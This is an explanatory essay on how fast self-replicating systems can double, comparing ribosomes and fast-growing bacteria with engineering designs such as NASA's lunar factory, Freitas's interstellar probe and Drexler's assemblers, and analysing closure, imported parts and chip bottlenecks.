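A cell builds its proteins with ribosomes, molecular machines that join amino acids into chains. A ribosome's own proteins contain about 7,500 amino acids, which other ribosomes have to assemble. Freitas and Merkle use an assembly rate of 15 to 40 amino acids a second. At 20 a second, a ribosome takes a little over six minutes to make the proteins for another one.

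This is a payback time, so the one-sector equation applies. If s is the share of protein-making that goes into new ribosomes, and nothing wears out, the growth rate is

g = s × 20 / 7,500 per second = 9.6s per hour.

Ribosomes that made only ribosomes could double in 4.3 minutes. Over the full range of assembly rates, the shortest possible doubling time is between two and six minutes. A real cell can't double that fast, because it also needs proteins to take in food, release energy and copy its DNA. At 20 amino acids a second, *Vibrio natriegens* has to devote about 46% of its protein production to ribosomes to grow at a rate of 4.43 per hour, while *E. coli*, growing at 2 per hour, needs 21%.

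At least half of a ribosome's weight is RNA, which the cell has to copy from its genes. Brückner and colleagues report 115,000 ribosomes per *Vibrio natriegens* cell at a growth rate of 4 per hour, so each cell must add almost 130 ribosomes every second. *E. coli* has 70,000 at half that growth rate and adds about 40 a second. *Vibrio natriegens* has at least 13 sets of the genes for ribosomal RNA, while *E. coli* has seven.

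Copying DNA is slower, but it doesn't have to delay division. *E. coli* takes about 40 minutes to copy its chromosome, yet it can divide every 20 minutes because it starts the next copy before finishing the last. As with the ten kilns, overlapping the work raises output even though each copy takes just as long.

Growth this fast uses a lot of energy. *Vibrio natriegens* can consume 3.9 times its dry weight in sugar every hour when it has oxygen. It takes up about 28 millimoles of oxygen per gram of dry cells per hour, more than twice as much as *E. coli*. At that rate it releases roughly 3.6 kilowatts of heat per kilogram of dry cells. Including the water inside the cells, that is about 1 kilowatt per kilogram, compared with the 60 watts per kilogram an Autofac would draw.

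Crowded cells soon run short of oxygen. Researchers have grown *Vibrio natriegens* to 60 grams of dry cells per litre. If all those cells took up oxygen at the full rate, they would use up the oxygen dissolved in the water in about half a second. Brückner and colleagues expect this to be a problem in large industrial tanks, where oxygen often can't enter the liquid fast enough even for slower-growing bacteria.

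Diffusion, the random drift of molecules, also favours small size, because the time it takes grows with the square of the distance. A small molecule takes about half a millisecond to cross a thousandth of a millimetre of water, around eight minutes to cross a millimetre and 14 hours to cross a centimetre. A bacterium can therefore rely on diffusion for its food. Cells in the middle of a lump of bacteria a centimetre thick would starve rather than double in ten minutes. Larger organisms need hearts, lungs or some other way to move food and oxygen.

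### From fruit flies to machines

Forethought argues that, with good enough technology, people or AI could build robots that double in number in days or weeks, as some animals do. A fruit fly has a brain and can see, walk, fly and find food. Fly populations can double in days and rat populations in weeks, so the laws of physics don't require a system with senses, limbs and a brain to take a year to copy itself.

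The first part of this argument is sound. The second also depends on the claim that robots useful to industry could be made as quickly as animals. One reason to doubt this is that a furnace or a power line can't consist mostly of water, as living things can. Fresh duckweed is more than 90% water, and its dry matter stores about 17 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram, so growing a kilogram of fresh plant means storing only about 1 MJ. Binder puts the embodied energy of steel at 13 MJ per kilogram and that of aluminium at 76.

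Flies and rats also have the advantage of eating things that other organisms have already made. For a machine, this would be like finding sheet metal, wire and bearings all over the ground. But this advantage can't explain the growth of plants and algae, which make their own sugars and proteins from much simpler ingredients.

Duckweed also shows that a solar collector can return the energy used to build it in much less than a year. Suppose a square metre of water carries 30 grams of dry plant matter, and the plants store 2% of the sunlight at a site that receives an average of 200 watts per square metre. The plants contain 0.5 MJ and store 0.35 MJ a day, so they take about 1.5 days to store as much energy as they contain. A square metre of Binder's solar film takes 4.1 MJ to make and collects that much in 1.2 days. The film collects ten times as much energy as the plants but takes eight times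 as much to build.

Unlike the film, duckweed doesn't supply electricity. Binder argues that nothing like algae could power a real economy, because algae can't generate electricity, hold up large structures or carry energy over long distances. People could burn dried algae or duckweed in a power station, but a station that turned a third of the heat into electricity would convert less than 1% of the original sunlight. It would need about 30 times as much land as the film, before counting the energy used for harvesting and drying. The plants' short payback time also leaves out the cables and converters needed to deliver power.

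Organisms also grow at these speeds only while food and space last. *E. coli* needs abundant food and no competing species to grow at full speed, according to Grow by Ginkgo, a website of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. At that speed, a single cell's descendants would fill an Olympic swimming pool after about 23 hours and match the volume of the Earth 20 hours later. Duckweed stops growing exponentially once it covers its pond, because new plants then shade old ones instead of catching more light. In a wild population whose size is stable over the long run, each individual leaves on average one surviving descendant per generation.

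A machine economy could supply its robots with materials and protect them from competitors, so crowding and competition don't refute Forethought's argument. But it would have to expand that supply as fast as the robots multiplied, and laboratory growth rates leave out the farms and factories that produce the organisms' food.

Evolution may also have left room for faster replication. Freitas and Merkle suggest that biology could set the minimum performance to expect from artificial replicators. Natural selection favors animals that leave descendants in a dangerous world, so animals spend resources on escaping predators, fighting disease and surviving hunger. Machines in a protected factory could avoid much of this. Freitas and Merkle calculate that reproductive organs, the parts of the body that serve replication directly, make up only about 0.14% of a man's weight and 0.16% of a woman's.

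However, organ weights understate how much effort animals put into reproduction. Eight newborn rats of 6 grams each weigh 16% as much as their 300-gram mother, and she still has to feed them. The argument that organisms could grow faster is also weaker for microbes than for animals. *Vibrio natriegens* already doubles in about twice the time its ribosomes would need to copy themselves if they made nothing else. A faster cell would need faster or simpler ribosomes, not just fewer other proteins to make.

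A reader of Forethought's note proposed a way to combine fast biological growth with large machines. Engineers would design small organisms that multiplied like fruit flies, then merge their biomass into larger biological robots, much as a caterpillar's body becomes a butterfly. The robots would build ordinary factories and mines. Growing one kilogram of biomass into a million tons takes 30 doublings, or one to three months at the rate fruit flies multiply. The last doubling would require at least half a million tons of food and water within one to three days.

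Even if biological robots worked and could double in days, they would mainly provide cheap labour. The steel mills, power plants and chip factories they built would take longer to double, and with 2017 production methods Binder's economy takes at least six months to double even when labour is free.

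## Engineering designs for self-replicating factories

A replicator is a machine, or set of machines, that can make a working copy of itself. Engineers have designed several from ordinary machinery such as diggers, furnaces and robot arms, with copying times from about four and a half months to 54 years. For at least two of these designs, the engineers chose the copying time first and then worked out how much machinery that would require.

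### Von Neumann's replicator

John von Neumann, who also created the growth model used with input-output tables, was the first to study seriously how a machine could copy itself. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, describe his idea in a report on NASA's 1980 summer study. The machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts and has four components:

- Instructions: a tape that describes how to build the rest of the machine.
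- Constructor: an arm that finds parts and joins them together.
- Copier: a device that duplicates the tape.
- Controller: a device that tells the other components when to work.

The constructor picks up a part, checks whether it is the one specified on the tape, and throws it back if not. When it has finished the new machine, the copier puts a duplicate of the tape inside. The controller then switches the new machine on.

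Von Neumann's design uses the tape in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions for building the rest of the machine, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. The tape therefore doesn't have to describe itself, which would require a description of the description, and so on without end.

This design shows that self-copying is logically possible, but not how long it takes. Suppose a copy needs 10,000 parts of 100 equally common kinds, and picking up and checking a part takes ten seconds. The constructor has to try 100 parts on average to find the right one, so it needs almost four months. With the parts already sorted into bins, it would need 28 hours. A factory that starts from soil also has to make the parts.

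### NASA's lunar factory

The NASA team designed a factory that would make everything out of lunar soil. It would begin as a 100-ton seed and unfold into a disc 120 metres across, under a canopy of solar panels. Robots would mine the soil, and a chemical plant would extract 18 elements from it. Other machines would cast parts and finish them with lasers, and robots would assemble them into new equipment.

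| Part of the seed | Weight in tons |
|---|---|
| Chemical plant | 15–76 |
| Solar canopy | 22 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20 |
| Assembly, storage and repair | 6–7 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
| Total | 63–146 |

The team chose 100 tons partly because it expected NASA to be able to deliver that much to the Moon. It also chose the copying time of one year, as a "strawman" figure to test. The calculation then runs from the time to the machinery:

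1. Some of the elements are rare, so each kilogram of product takes 40 kg of soil. A 100-ton copy takes 4,000 tons, or 0.127 kg a second for a year.
2. A mining robot needs eight hours per load, including time for other jobs. The robots must therefore carry 3.7 tons between them on each trip, which takes 4.4 tons of robots.
3. Earlier designs for similar chemical plants weigh 140 to 600 tons for every kilogram of soil they process per second. At about 0.13 kg a second, the plant weighs 18 to 78 tons, close to the range in the table.
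4. Fabrication and assembly have to turn out 100 tons of finished parts a year, or 0.0032 kg a second.

The total weight is 63 to 146 tons. Because 100 tons lies within that range, the team tentatively considered a one-year copying time feasible.

The calculation can also run in the other direction. If everything except the chemical plant weighs 48 tons, the lowest estimate, a 100-ton seed has 52 tons left for the plant. The time needed to refine the soil is then

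soil to process × plant weight per unit of throughput / plant weight.

This gives 4 to 18 months. At the short end, the seed would also need more mining and fabrication equipment, leaving less weight for refining.

The result depends heavily on which materials the factory uses. To supply all 84 elements in American industrial products, it would have to process almost 3,000 kg of soil per kilogram of product. The same chemical plant would then take about 75 times as long.

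The power estimate looks more generous. The seed uses 1.7 megawatts, or about 530 megajoules per kilogram of product, which is much more than it takes to make a kilogram of aluminium. Solar panels that covered the whole disc and were 15% efficient would supply about 1.5 megawatts on average during the lunar day.

The "year" is a working year, however, and the team's growth table counts each one as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle during the two-week lunar nights. The seed also needs its first working year to unpack, so the first copy is ready after four calendar years.

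Growth then depends on how the factories divide the work. If each builds its own copy, their number doubles every working year. If they all work together on one copy at a time, each new factory can start helping sooner, and the number doubles in about 0.69 working years. The one-sector equation gives the same speedup when output is put to use immediately.

| Working years since landing | Calendar years | Factories if each builds its own copy | Factories if all work together |
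|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 16 | 83 |
| 10 | 20 | 512 | 12,367 |
| 15 | 30 | 16,384 | 1,835,426 |

In Freitas and Gilbreath's table, output takes 20 calendar years to reach about a million tons a year, even if all the factories work together, although they write that it could do so "in just 10 years".

The team also considered factories that stop copying themselves early. In one plan, each factory builds three copies and then switches to other products, so one factory becomes 40 after three rounds. Vontiesenhausen and Darbro's *Self-replicating systems* analyses several such schemes and proposes a 20-year programme to develop and demonstrate the technology.

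### Freitas's interstellar probe

Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, designed a probe that could explore the galaxy by copying itself at each star, so its builders wouldn't have to launch every probe from home. The probe lands a 443-ton seed on a moon of a giant planet, and the seed grows into a 346,000-ton factory in 500 years. The factory then spends another 500 years building a new probe, which weighs over ten million tons, mostly fuel.

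Growing first saves a great deal of time. If the seed started building the probe immediately, it would need 390,000 years.

Freitas chose both 500-year periods. The seed has to grow 780-fold in the first one, which requires a growth rate of 0.0133 per year and a doubling time of 52 years. Freitas and Merkle later listed the copying time as 53.7 years, which matches growth of 1.3% compounded once a year. Only the seed doubles in that time, and copying the whole probe takes 1,000 years.

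The design shows how much the speed of production varies from one kind of machine to another. Freitas based most of his rates on the industry of his time, but assumed that refineries would become ten times as productive.

| Machines | Weight in the seed | Time to process their own weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | 4.8 tons | 11 minutes |
| Refining | 111 tons | 4 hours |
| Alloys and basic shapes | 1 ton | 10 days |
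| Making ordinary parts | 1 ton | 7 days |
| Assembling ordinary parts | 1 ton | 7 days |
| Making electronics | 81 tons | 32 years |
| Assembling electronics | 81 tons | 32 years |

Refineries process their own weight in ore in four hours, but each kilogram of seed takes 26,800 kg of ore, so they need 13 years to refine their own weight in materials. The refineries make up a quarter of the seed, so refining enough for the whole seed takes 52 years. Spare parts raise this to 76 years, and multiplying by 0.693 gives a doubling time of about 53 years.

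Lead accounts for about 22,600 of the 26,800 kg of ore needed per kilogram of seed, because it makes up 0.34% of the seed but only 0.15 parts per million of the ore. The seed contains that much lead because Freitas based its composition on everything the United States consumed from 1972 to 1976, with some adjustments. A design without lead could refine its materials six times as fast.

The choice of materials also explains most of the difference between the probe and the lunar factory. With the lunar factory's 40 kg of raw material per kilogram of product, and without the tenfold improvement in refineries, the 76 years would fall to just over one year, almost the same as the lunar factory's working year. The two designs' assumptions about refining are therefore largely consistent.

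The lunar factory and probe designs agree less about electronics. The lunar factory has to make a 2.2-ton central computer every year. At the probe's production rates, this would take 70 tons of equipment to make the electronics and another 70 tons to assemble them, which together is more than the entire seed weighs. If only a tenth of the computer's weight were electronics, each step would need 7 tons. The NASA team allows 3 tons for electronics production in its summary table and 7 tons in an appendix. Its lowest estimate for fabrication, 0.1 tons, can't include the electronics plant.

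Freitas had the same problem with the probe. His first calculation called for 709 tons of machines to make electronics, more than the whole seed. He solved it by having half of the electronics-making machines spend 267 years making more of their own kind before making computers. Modern chips do far more computing per kilogram than those of the 1970s, so a new design could need much less of this equipment.

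### Lackner and Wendt's desert machines

In 1995 Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a colony of specialised robots, called auxons, that would build more robots and solar panels from desert soil, air and sunlight. Discover's *Robot Build Thyself* describes suitcase-sized machines running on ceramic tracks among solar panels in New Mexico. Some would scrape up an inch of soil, and others would carry it to electric ovens to extract metals such as iron and aluminium.

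Freitas and Merkle list the auxons at about 20 kg, with a copying time of about 139 days. But 20 kg is a plausible weight for one robot, and a single auxon can't copy itself. Copying takes a whole colony, with ovens and a large field of solar panels, which weighs much more.

To double in 139 days, the whole colony must generate as much energy as was used to build it within 200 days, assuming new equipment starts work as soon as it is ready. Solar panels alone take about a year to repay the energy used to make them in many places, and about 160 days in India. The auxons would have to match today's best panels while also supplying the energy to make robots, tracks and ovens. This might be possible with better panels, but little energy could be wasted.

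Later proposals for space industry are more gradual. Metzger and colleagues suggested that a settlement could begin with partial self-replication and reach full self-replication as its infrastructure grew. Early growth would then depend on deliveries from Earth as well as on how fast the local machines work.

### Comparison with living things

Freitas and Merkle write that the probe, the lunar factory and the auxons all lie close to the trend for living things, in which copying time rises with the fourth root of weight. The formula gives quite different times:

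| Design | Weight | Listed copying time | Time from the formula | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe seed | 443 tons | 53.7 years | 14.6 years | 3.7 times slower |
| Lunar factory | 100 tons | 1 year | 10 years | 10 times faster |
| Auxons | 20 kg | 139 days | 1.2 years | 3.1 times faster |

These differences matter a great deal for economic growth, though they look small on a chart that covers nearly 20 orders of magnitude in weight. The probe's seed weighs 4.4 times as much as the lunar factory, so the formula predicts it will take 1.5 times as long to copy itself, but its listed time is 54 times as long.

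The chart's points for the probe and the lunar factory use growth periods that the designers chose rather than measured, so even a close match to the trend would be weak evidence about machines. If the NASA team had tested a copying time of three years, the factory would have appeared closer to the trend without any change in technology.

### What engineers have built

Nobody has built a factory that copies itself from raw materials. The NASA team expected to reach that goal in four stages:

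- A robot assembles a copy of itself from ready-made parts, and the copy then does the same.
- The robot also assembles other useful products.
- The system makes all its own parts from metal bars, ingots and sheets.
- The system starts from ores and soil.

Existing replicators have reached only the first stage. Suthakorn, Chirikjian and colleagues demonstrated a LEGO robot that assembles a copy of itself from prefabricated modules. Penrose, Jacobson and Morowitz had built even simpler self-copying devices decades earlier. Freitas notes that about 30 bits can describe some simple machines of this period. The NASA team estimated that describing its lunar factory would take 272 billion bits.

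A fast copying time at this stage mostly reflects how much work somebody did beforehand. In an extreme case the NASA team considered, a robot could "reproduce" by inserting a fuse into another robot that was otherwise complete. This would take a few seconds, but that figure would exclude all the work of building the rest of the second robot.

Suppose a robot can assemble a copy in ten minutes from a kit of motors, chips and frames, and has 1,023 kits. After ten doublings, or 100 minutes, there are 1,024 robots and no kits left. From then on, the number of robots can grow only as fast as other factories make kits. If those factories and their suppliers take a year to double, the number of robots will also take a year to double in the long run.

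Machines that make some of their own parts are a step towards the third stage. Foresight Institute's *Feynman’s Path to Nanotech (part 3)* estimates that RepRap, a 3D printer designed to print its own parts, is about a quarter of a self-replicating machine, because it makes about half its parts and making parts is about half the job. Assembly is the other half.

The same article explains why replicators are hard to design. Engineers usually know what a factory has to make before they design it, but a replicator's product is the replicator itself. If it needs a bearing, the engineers have to add a machine that makes bearings, and that machine needs parts of its own. They have to keep revising the design until the replicator can make all of its parts. According to the Foresight Institute, most published designs either start with complex ready-made parts or become extremely complicated because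 they start with raw materials.

### Whether a slow replicator would repay its investors

George Friedman, an engineering professor, asked why no self-replicating machines existed if they were as easy to build as enthusiasts told him. Freitas and Merkle answer that a millionfold expansion would take 2 to 20 years, which is too long for venture capitalists, who want their money back in 3 to 5 years.

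Investors wouldn't have to wait for a millionfold expansion to profit. The table shows what a dollar of equipment would be worth after five years if it needed no human operators and every copy was worth as much as the original. The last column discounts that value at 30% a year, a demanding rate of return.

| Replicator | Value after five years | Value today at a 30% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
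| Auxons, doubling in 139 days | $9,000 | $2,400 |
| Factory doubling every year | $32 | $8.60 |
| Lunar factory, including two years to unpack | $2.80 | $0.76 |
| Probe seed | $1.07 | $0.29 |

A factory that doubled every year would be an excellent investment, even for someone who planned to sell after five years. The lunar factory would fall short because of its long set-up and idle nights, and the probe would never earn a 30% return. So the argument works against replicators that take many years to double, but not against those that take months or a year.

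The values in the table are too high for large numbers of copies, because prices would fall as supply grew. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of self-copying machines that extract gold from seawater, which would soon produce so much that gold lost most of its value. Investors would do better with replicators that could switch to whatever product was scarce. Investors would also have to recover the cost of designing the first replicator, which the table doesn't include.

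The argument is considerably stronger when the machines need human operators. Feynman estimates in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* that paying a machinist to copy a machine shop would cost a year's wages, about the price of the machines excluding their steel. Copying the machines would therefore cost the owner about as much as buying them, so repeating the process would never bring a profit.

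Without that wage, the owner would pay mainly for materials and power, and the same one-year copying time would be very profitable. Nobody has yet been able to automate all the work, and this is probably a better explanation than slow copying for why nobody has built a large replicator.

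## Parts a factory cannot make for itself

Even if machines did all the work, a factory that could not make one of its own parts would need an outside supply of that part to copy itself. Closure is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and information that a replicator can supply for itself. Engineers call the parts it cannot make "vitamins". Freitas and Merkle explain the term by noting that people build their bodies from food but have to take in vitamin C, which most other vertebrates can make.

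### Kinds of closure

Freitas and Gilbreath list three requirements for a factory that copies itself without help:

- Matter: it can make and assemble all its own parts.
- Energy: it can generate enough power, in the right form.
- Information: it can control all the work.

A lunar factory that people supervised from Earth would lack closure in information, even if it made all its own parts and power. Solving one supply problem can also create another. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) proposes building nuclear reactors from lunar resources so that factories could work through the lunar night. The factories would then also have to make the reactors and their fuel.

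The NASA team asked whether the factory could make every type of part, enough of each, and all of them fast enough. Suppose a factory contains 100 bearings. If its only bearing grinder wears out after making 60, the factory can make every type of part but not enough of them. If the grinder lasts but makes only 50 bearings a year, the factory can copy itself, but each copy takes at least two years.

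Closure compares what a factory makes with what the factory itself contains. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit took in iron ore, coal and rubber and made nearly every part of its cars, according to Freitas and Merkle. But closure depends on whether the complex could also have made its own equipment, such as furnaces and presses, and its car production doesn't show that.

### Mass, number and value

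The same machine can have very different closure depending on how engineers count. Suppose a 100 kg machine contains these parts:

| Parts | Weight | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel parts | 95 kg | 60 | $1,000 |
| Motors and bearings | 4 kg | 40 | $1,000 |
| Electronics | 1 kg | 300 | $2,000 |

If the machine can make only its own steel parts, its closure is 95% by mass, 15% by number of parts and 25% by value. If the electronics sit on two circuit boards and each board counts as one part, closure by number rises to 59%.

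Mass is the useful measure of the parts a factory on the Moon must import, because launch costs depend on weight. On Earth, value is usually better, because it roughly shows how much work outside suppliers have to do. The number of parts is a poor guide to both launch costs and suppliers' work.

### How imports limit growth

If c is closure by mass, each ton of new factory needs 1 − c tons of imports. A ton of imports therefore supports

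1 / (1 − c) tons of factory.

A 100-ton factory that can make 95% of its own mass has to import the other 5 tons for each copy. Ten doublings turn one factory into 1,024, and the 1,023 copies need about 5,100 tons of imports, half of it for the last doubling.

| Closure by mass | Factory per ton of imports | Imports for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tons | 10,230 tons |
| 95% | 20 tons | 5,115 tons |
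| 96% | 25 tons | 4,092 tons |
| 99% | 100 tons | 1,023 tons |

Suppose the factory can double every year but receives only 50 tons of imports a year. It grows exponentially for almost four years, until it weighs about 1,440 tons and uses all the imports. After that it adds 1,000 tons a year, so the next three doublings take 1.4, 2.9 and 5.8 years. If a tenth of the factory wears out each year and the replacements need the same share of imports, growth stops at 10,000 tons.

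If imports grow exponentially but more slowly than the factory could, the factory's growth eventually slows to the same rate as the imports. A factory that depends on an economy growing 3% a year will end up growing 3% a year too. Raising closure from 95% to 99% cuts the imported share from 5% to 1%, so the same imports can support five times as much factory. This allows about 2.3 more doublings at full speed, but imports still limit the final growth rate unless closure is complete.

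The need for outside parts hardly limits a factory's growth while the factory is tiny compared with its suppliers. The RepRap printer, for example, needs motors and electronics from outside. Jones, Haufe and colleagues estimate in *RepRap* that there were about 2,500 machines after a year and a half. Their number would have doubled every seven weeks if all of them had descended from one printer, but people made some with commercial printers and laser cutters. At that scale, the few thousand sets of motors needed were easy to find.

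Feynman's miniature machine shop, the Autofac, would soon need more parts than its suppliers could make. He plans for a thousand Autofacs after one year and a billion after three. Even after the Autofacs had their own steel and power, each new one would need a one-kilogram "starter pack" of electronics and other parts. A billion packs weigh a million tons, and suppliers would have to double their output about every five weeks to keep up.

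A shipment of vitamins can also run out. In *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023), a single probe carries enough for 3,000 replicators. The paper calls this 100% closure until the supplies are gone, which would happen in fewer than twelve doublings.

Materials that a factory uses up count as imports too. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) includes pure chemicals, electrodes and the gases that some processes need. Leaving out power equipment and spare parts, its calculation of when a plant on another world has saved as much imported mass as it weighs comes down to

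payback time = weight of the plant / (imports it replaces per year − imports it uses per year).

If a 20-ton plant replaces 50 tons of imports a year and uses 10 tons of other imports, it saves its own weight in imports in six months. If it uses 45 tons, this takes four years, and if it uses 50, the plant never saves its own weight.

### Closure figures for actual designs

RepRap is a 3D printer that people have built and run. Jones and colleagues report that it makes 48% of its own parts by number, leaving out nuts, bolts and washers. These fasteners make up 73% of all the parts, so including them lowers the share to 13%. Sells (2009), in *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, expected redesign to raise the 48% to 67%. Three new tool heads, for printing resin, conductive alloy and flexible polymer, could then raise it to 94%. People would still have to assemble the copies.

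The other figures are calculations or claims:

| Design | Closure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Space factories in studies from 1979–1980 | 90–96% | Materials, for factories that don't copy themselves |
| NASA's lunar factory | 100% | Chemical elements by mass |
| Lunar industry supplied with asteroid material | 100% | Materials |
| Autofac with its own steel | 92% | Mass of inputs |
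| Autofac with its own steel and lubricants | 98% | Mass of inputs |

NASA's 100% means that the soil contains enough of every element on the team's list. It doesn't show that the factory could turn those elements into working chips. Feynman got his percentages for the Autofac by scaling down the materials that the whole US economy uses, rather than by counting the machine's parts. He agrees that the vitamins are worth far more per kilogram than the steel, but one critic thought he had underestimated the share of total effort needed to make them.

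Other space proposals call for only partial closure. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) concludes that a probe could in theory copy all its systems, but would bring its circuits, power cables and other electrical parts from Earth because the machines that make them are hard to make. The factory in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) makes simple machines and imports most of the complicated ones. On Mars or Mercury, it would need more astronauts as it grew, so their supply could also limit its growth.

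### Why the last few per cent are hard

The parts that designers leave out are often small, but each needs a long supply chain:

- Chips need very pure materials and equipment that works to tiny tolerances.
- Motors need copper wire, insulation, thin plates of special steel and often strong magnets.
- Bearings need hardened steel and precise grinding.
- Lubricants need a chemical industry. They and cutting fluids make up 6% of the Autofac's inputs, three times as much as everything else that isn't steel.
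- Optics, such as camera lenses, need pure glass and accurate polishing.

Each machine that fills a gap adds parts of its own to the list. Suppose a design starts with 1,000 types of part, and making each type adds, on average, a new types to the list. The complete list then contains

1,000 / (1 − a) types.

If a is 0.5, the factory has to make 2,000 types of part, and if a is 0.9, 10,000. If a is 1 or more, the number of types is infinite. Freitas and Gilbreath say the number must be finite, because existing industry makes all its own machines. They add that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

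A factory that makes its own chips has to be large. Freitas and Merkle quote George Friedman's observation that it takes many tons of equipment to make a few ounces of chips. They calculate that a chip-making machine weighing several tons would take 24 days to make its own weight in chips, at one chip a minute. That estimate is too short, because it implies that each chip weighs several ounces. If each chip weighed one gram, a three-ton machine would take almost six years at the same rate.

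But a factory needs only enough chips for its copy. That machine would make a hundred one-gram chips in less than two hours, then sit idle until the next copy. Yet every complete copy has to include another three-ton machine. Modern equipment is much heavier. According to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, the machines that print the most advanced chips weigh 180 tons each. That is nearly twice the weight of NASA's entire lunar factory.

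Rare elements cause a similar problem. The soil a factory has to process for each kilogram of product is

element's share of the product / (its share of the soil × the fraction recovered).

Lunar soil contains 14.4 parts per million of copper, and the NASA team assumed that the factory could recover 93% of it. If copper makes up 0.1% of the factory's mass, each kilogram of product takes 75 kg of soil. A factory that processed only 10 kg of soil per kilogram of product would get about an eighth of the copper it needed. Its closure by mass would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points, but most of its motors would have no windings.

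The NASA team found that 2 to 14 kg of soil per kilogram of product was enough for more than 90% closure. Full closure required 45 kg for the team's own design and 1,631 kg for a mix of 28 elements. The team concluded that importing the last 5–10% might be cheaper.

### Closure and copying speed

A more complete factory usually takes longer to copy, because its machines have more to build. Suppose the 95% closed factory weighs 100 tons and doubles every year, and adding equipment to make the last 5% raises its weight to 200 tons. If the new equipment makes only the parts that used to be imported, the original machines have twice as much to build, and the factory doubles every two years. The table compares the two factories when the incomplete one receives 50 tons of imports a year and nothing wears out.

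| Time | 95% closure | Full closure |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 tons | 200 tons |
| 5 years | 2,600 tons | 1,100 tons |
| 10 years | 7,600 tons | 6,400 tons |
| 15 years | 12,600 tons | 36,200 tons |

The incomplete factory is ahead for most of the first eleven years, but after that the complete one has a growing lead. The best plan may be for a factory to import some parts at first and make them itself later.

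*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes a lunar industry that gradually stops importing parts. The first machines come from Earth and build a cruder second generation. Later generations import boxes of electronics, then only chips, and finally make the chips themselves. Metzger and colleagues think making nearly all the parts on the Moon is vastly easier than making all of them, but that after a few decades of exponential growth even the chips would become too expensive to launch.

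In one rough model, 12 tons of equipment from Earth grow into 156 tons of lunar industry in about 20 years. With faster manufacturing and 41 tons from Earth, the total could reach 40,000 tons. One laboratory could make chips for the whole Moon, so each site wouldn't need its own chip plant.

The asteroid proposal avoids chips in a different way, by controlling most of its machines with mechanical devices that 18th- and 19th-century methods could produce. These devices are much easier to make than electronics, but they suit repetitive work better than changing tasks.

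### Whether chips could hold back a whole economy

The world economy has full closure by definition, because it has no outside suppliers. It already makes every type of part it uses, although people still do much of the work. Its doubling time depends on whether it can make every part fast enough. If all production needed chips in fixed proportions and chip output grew only 14% a year, the economy would eventually grow no faster than that. But an economy can build more chip factories, unlike a single factory that depends on imported chips.

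In 2026 a reader suggested to Binder that advanced chips could be the main bottleneck, but still expected fairly fast growth overall. Binder replied that chip production needs only a small share of the economy's capital, even at pessimistic prices, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by expanding the chip industry.

The reader was not convinced that extra spending would be enough to expand such a complex industry so quickly, and thought chips might become the limit at the fourth doubling rather than the first. Another participant asked whether the problem applied only to the most advanced chips, since production of older types might be much easier to expand.

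Chips could still limit growth despite being a small share of capital. Bearings are cheap too, but machines can't run without them. The small share does mean that the economy could afford to expand chip production if it knew how. The advanced printing machines cost about $300 million each. Even at 65 a quarter, the higher of the two output figures in the Samsung engineer's article, a year's production would cost $78 billion, or about 0.3% of US output. It is harder to say how quickly their manufacturer could add skilled machines, mirrors and assembly halls.

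Binder's reply about lead times works best once growth is steady. If the economy doubles every year and a chip factory takes three years to build, builders must each year start eight factories for every one they finish, which they can do if they have planned for it. But when automation first arrives, they may not have started the extra factories. The four to five years Binder gives for the first doubling leave time for new factories to open only if work on them begins almost immediately.

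Older chips would ease a shortage. Even if they required ten times as much capital for the same computing, growth would probably slow less than in Binder's tenfold-cost case, which also makes robot bodies ten times as expensive. However, older chips would use more electricity.

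## Replication times claimed for molecular manufacturing

Molecular manufacturing is a proposal to avoid the long supply chains behind chips, bearings and motors by making almost everything with one method. Machines of molecular size would place molecules one at a time, in chosen positions, to build a finished product. Nobody has built such a machine, but supporters calculate that it could copy itself in minutes or hours.

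In a 1959 talk that Freitas and Merkle quote at length, the physicist Richard Feynman suggested a way to reach that scale. A remotely operated machine shop would build a copy of itself a quarter of the size, the copy would build a still smaller one, and so on. He calculated that a billion lathes at 1/4,000 scale would contain less than 2% of the material in one full-size lathe. By the scaling rule for miniature lathes, together they would cut about 60 times as much metal per hour as the full-size lathe.

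According to Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a machine in 1981 that would position molecules directly, and in 1986 he named it an assembler. The tip of its arm would carry a reactive fragment of a few atoms. The arm would press the fragment against the right spot on an unfinished part, a chemical bond would form, and the arm would pull away, leaving the fragment behind. This process, called mechanosynthesis, differs from ordinary chemistry, in which molecules meet at random in a liquid or gas.

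### Drexler's thousand seconds

Drexler estimated the copying time in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), in a passage that Freitas and Merkle reproduce:

copying time = atoms in the device / atoms placed per second.

| Part of the replicator | Atoms |
|---|---|
| One assembler, with its arm | 1 million |
| Each additional arm | About 1 million |
| Simple computer | About 100 million |
| Total, with tape readers and chemical processors | Less than 150 million |
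| Total used in the calculation | 1 billion |

An arm that places a million atoms a second would take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to place a billion atoms. Without the safety margin, the count falls to 150 million atoms, which would take two and a half minutes.

Drexler gave two reasons for assuming that an assembler could handle a million atoms a second. Some fast enzymes process almost a million molecules a second, even though they have to wait for each one to drift into place. An assembler's arm would be about 50 million times shorter than a human arm, so it could move back and forth about 50 million times as often. A million movements a second would be as leisurely for such an arm as one movement a minute for a person. Both comparisons concern how fast parts can move or react, and don't show that an arm could pick up a new fragment, place it correctly and return for another at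 that speed.

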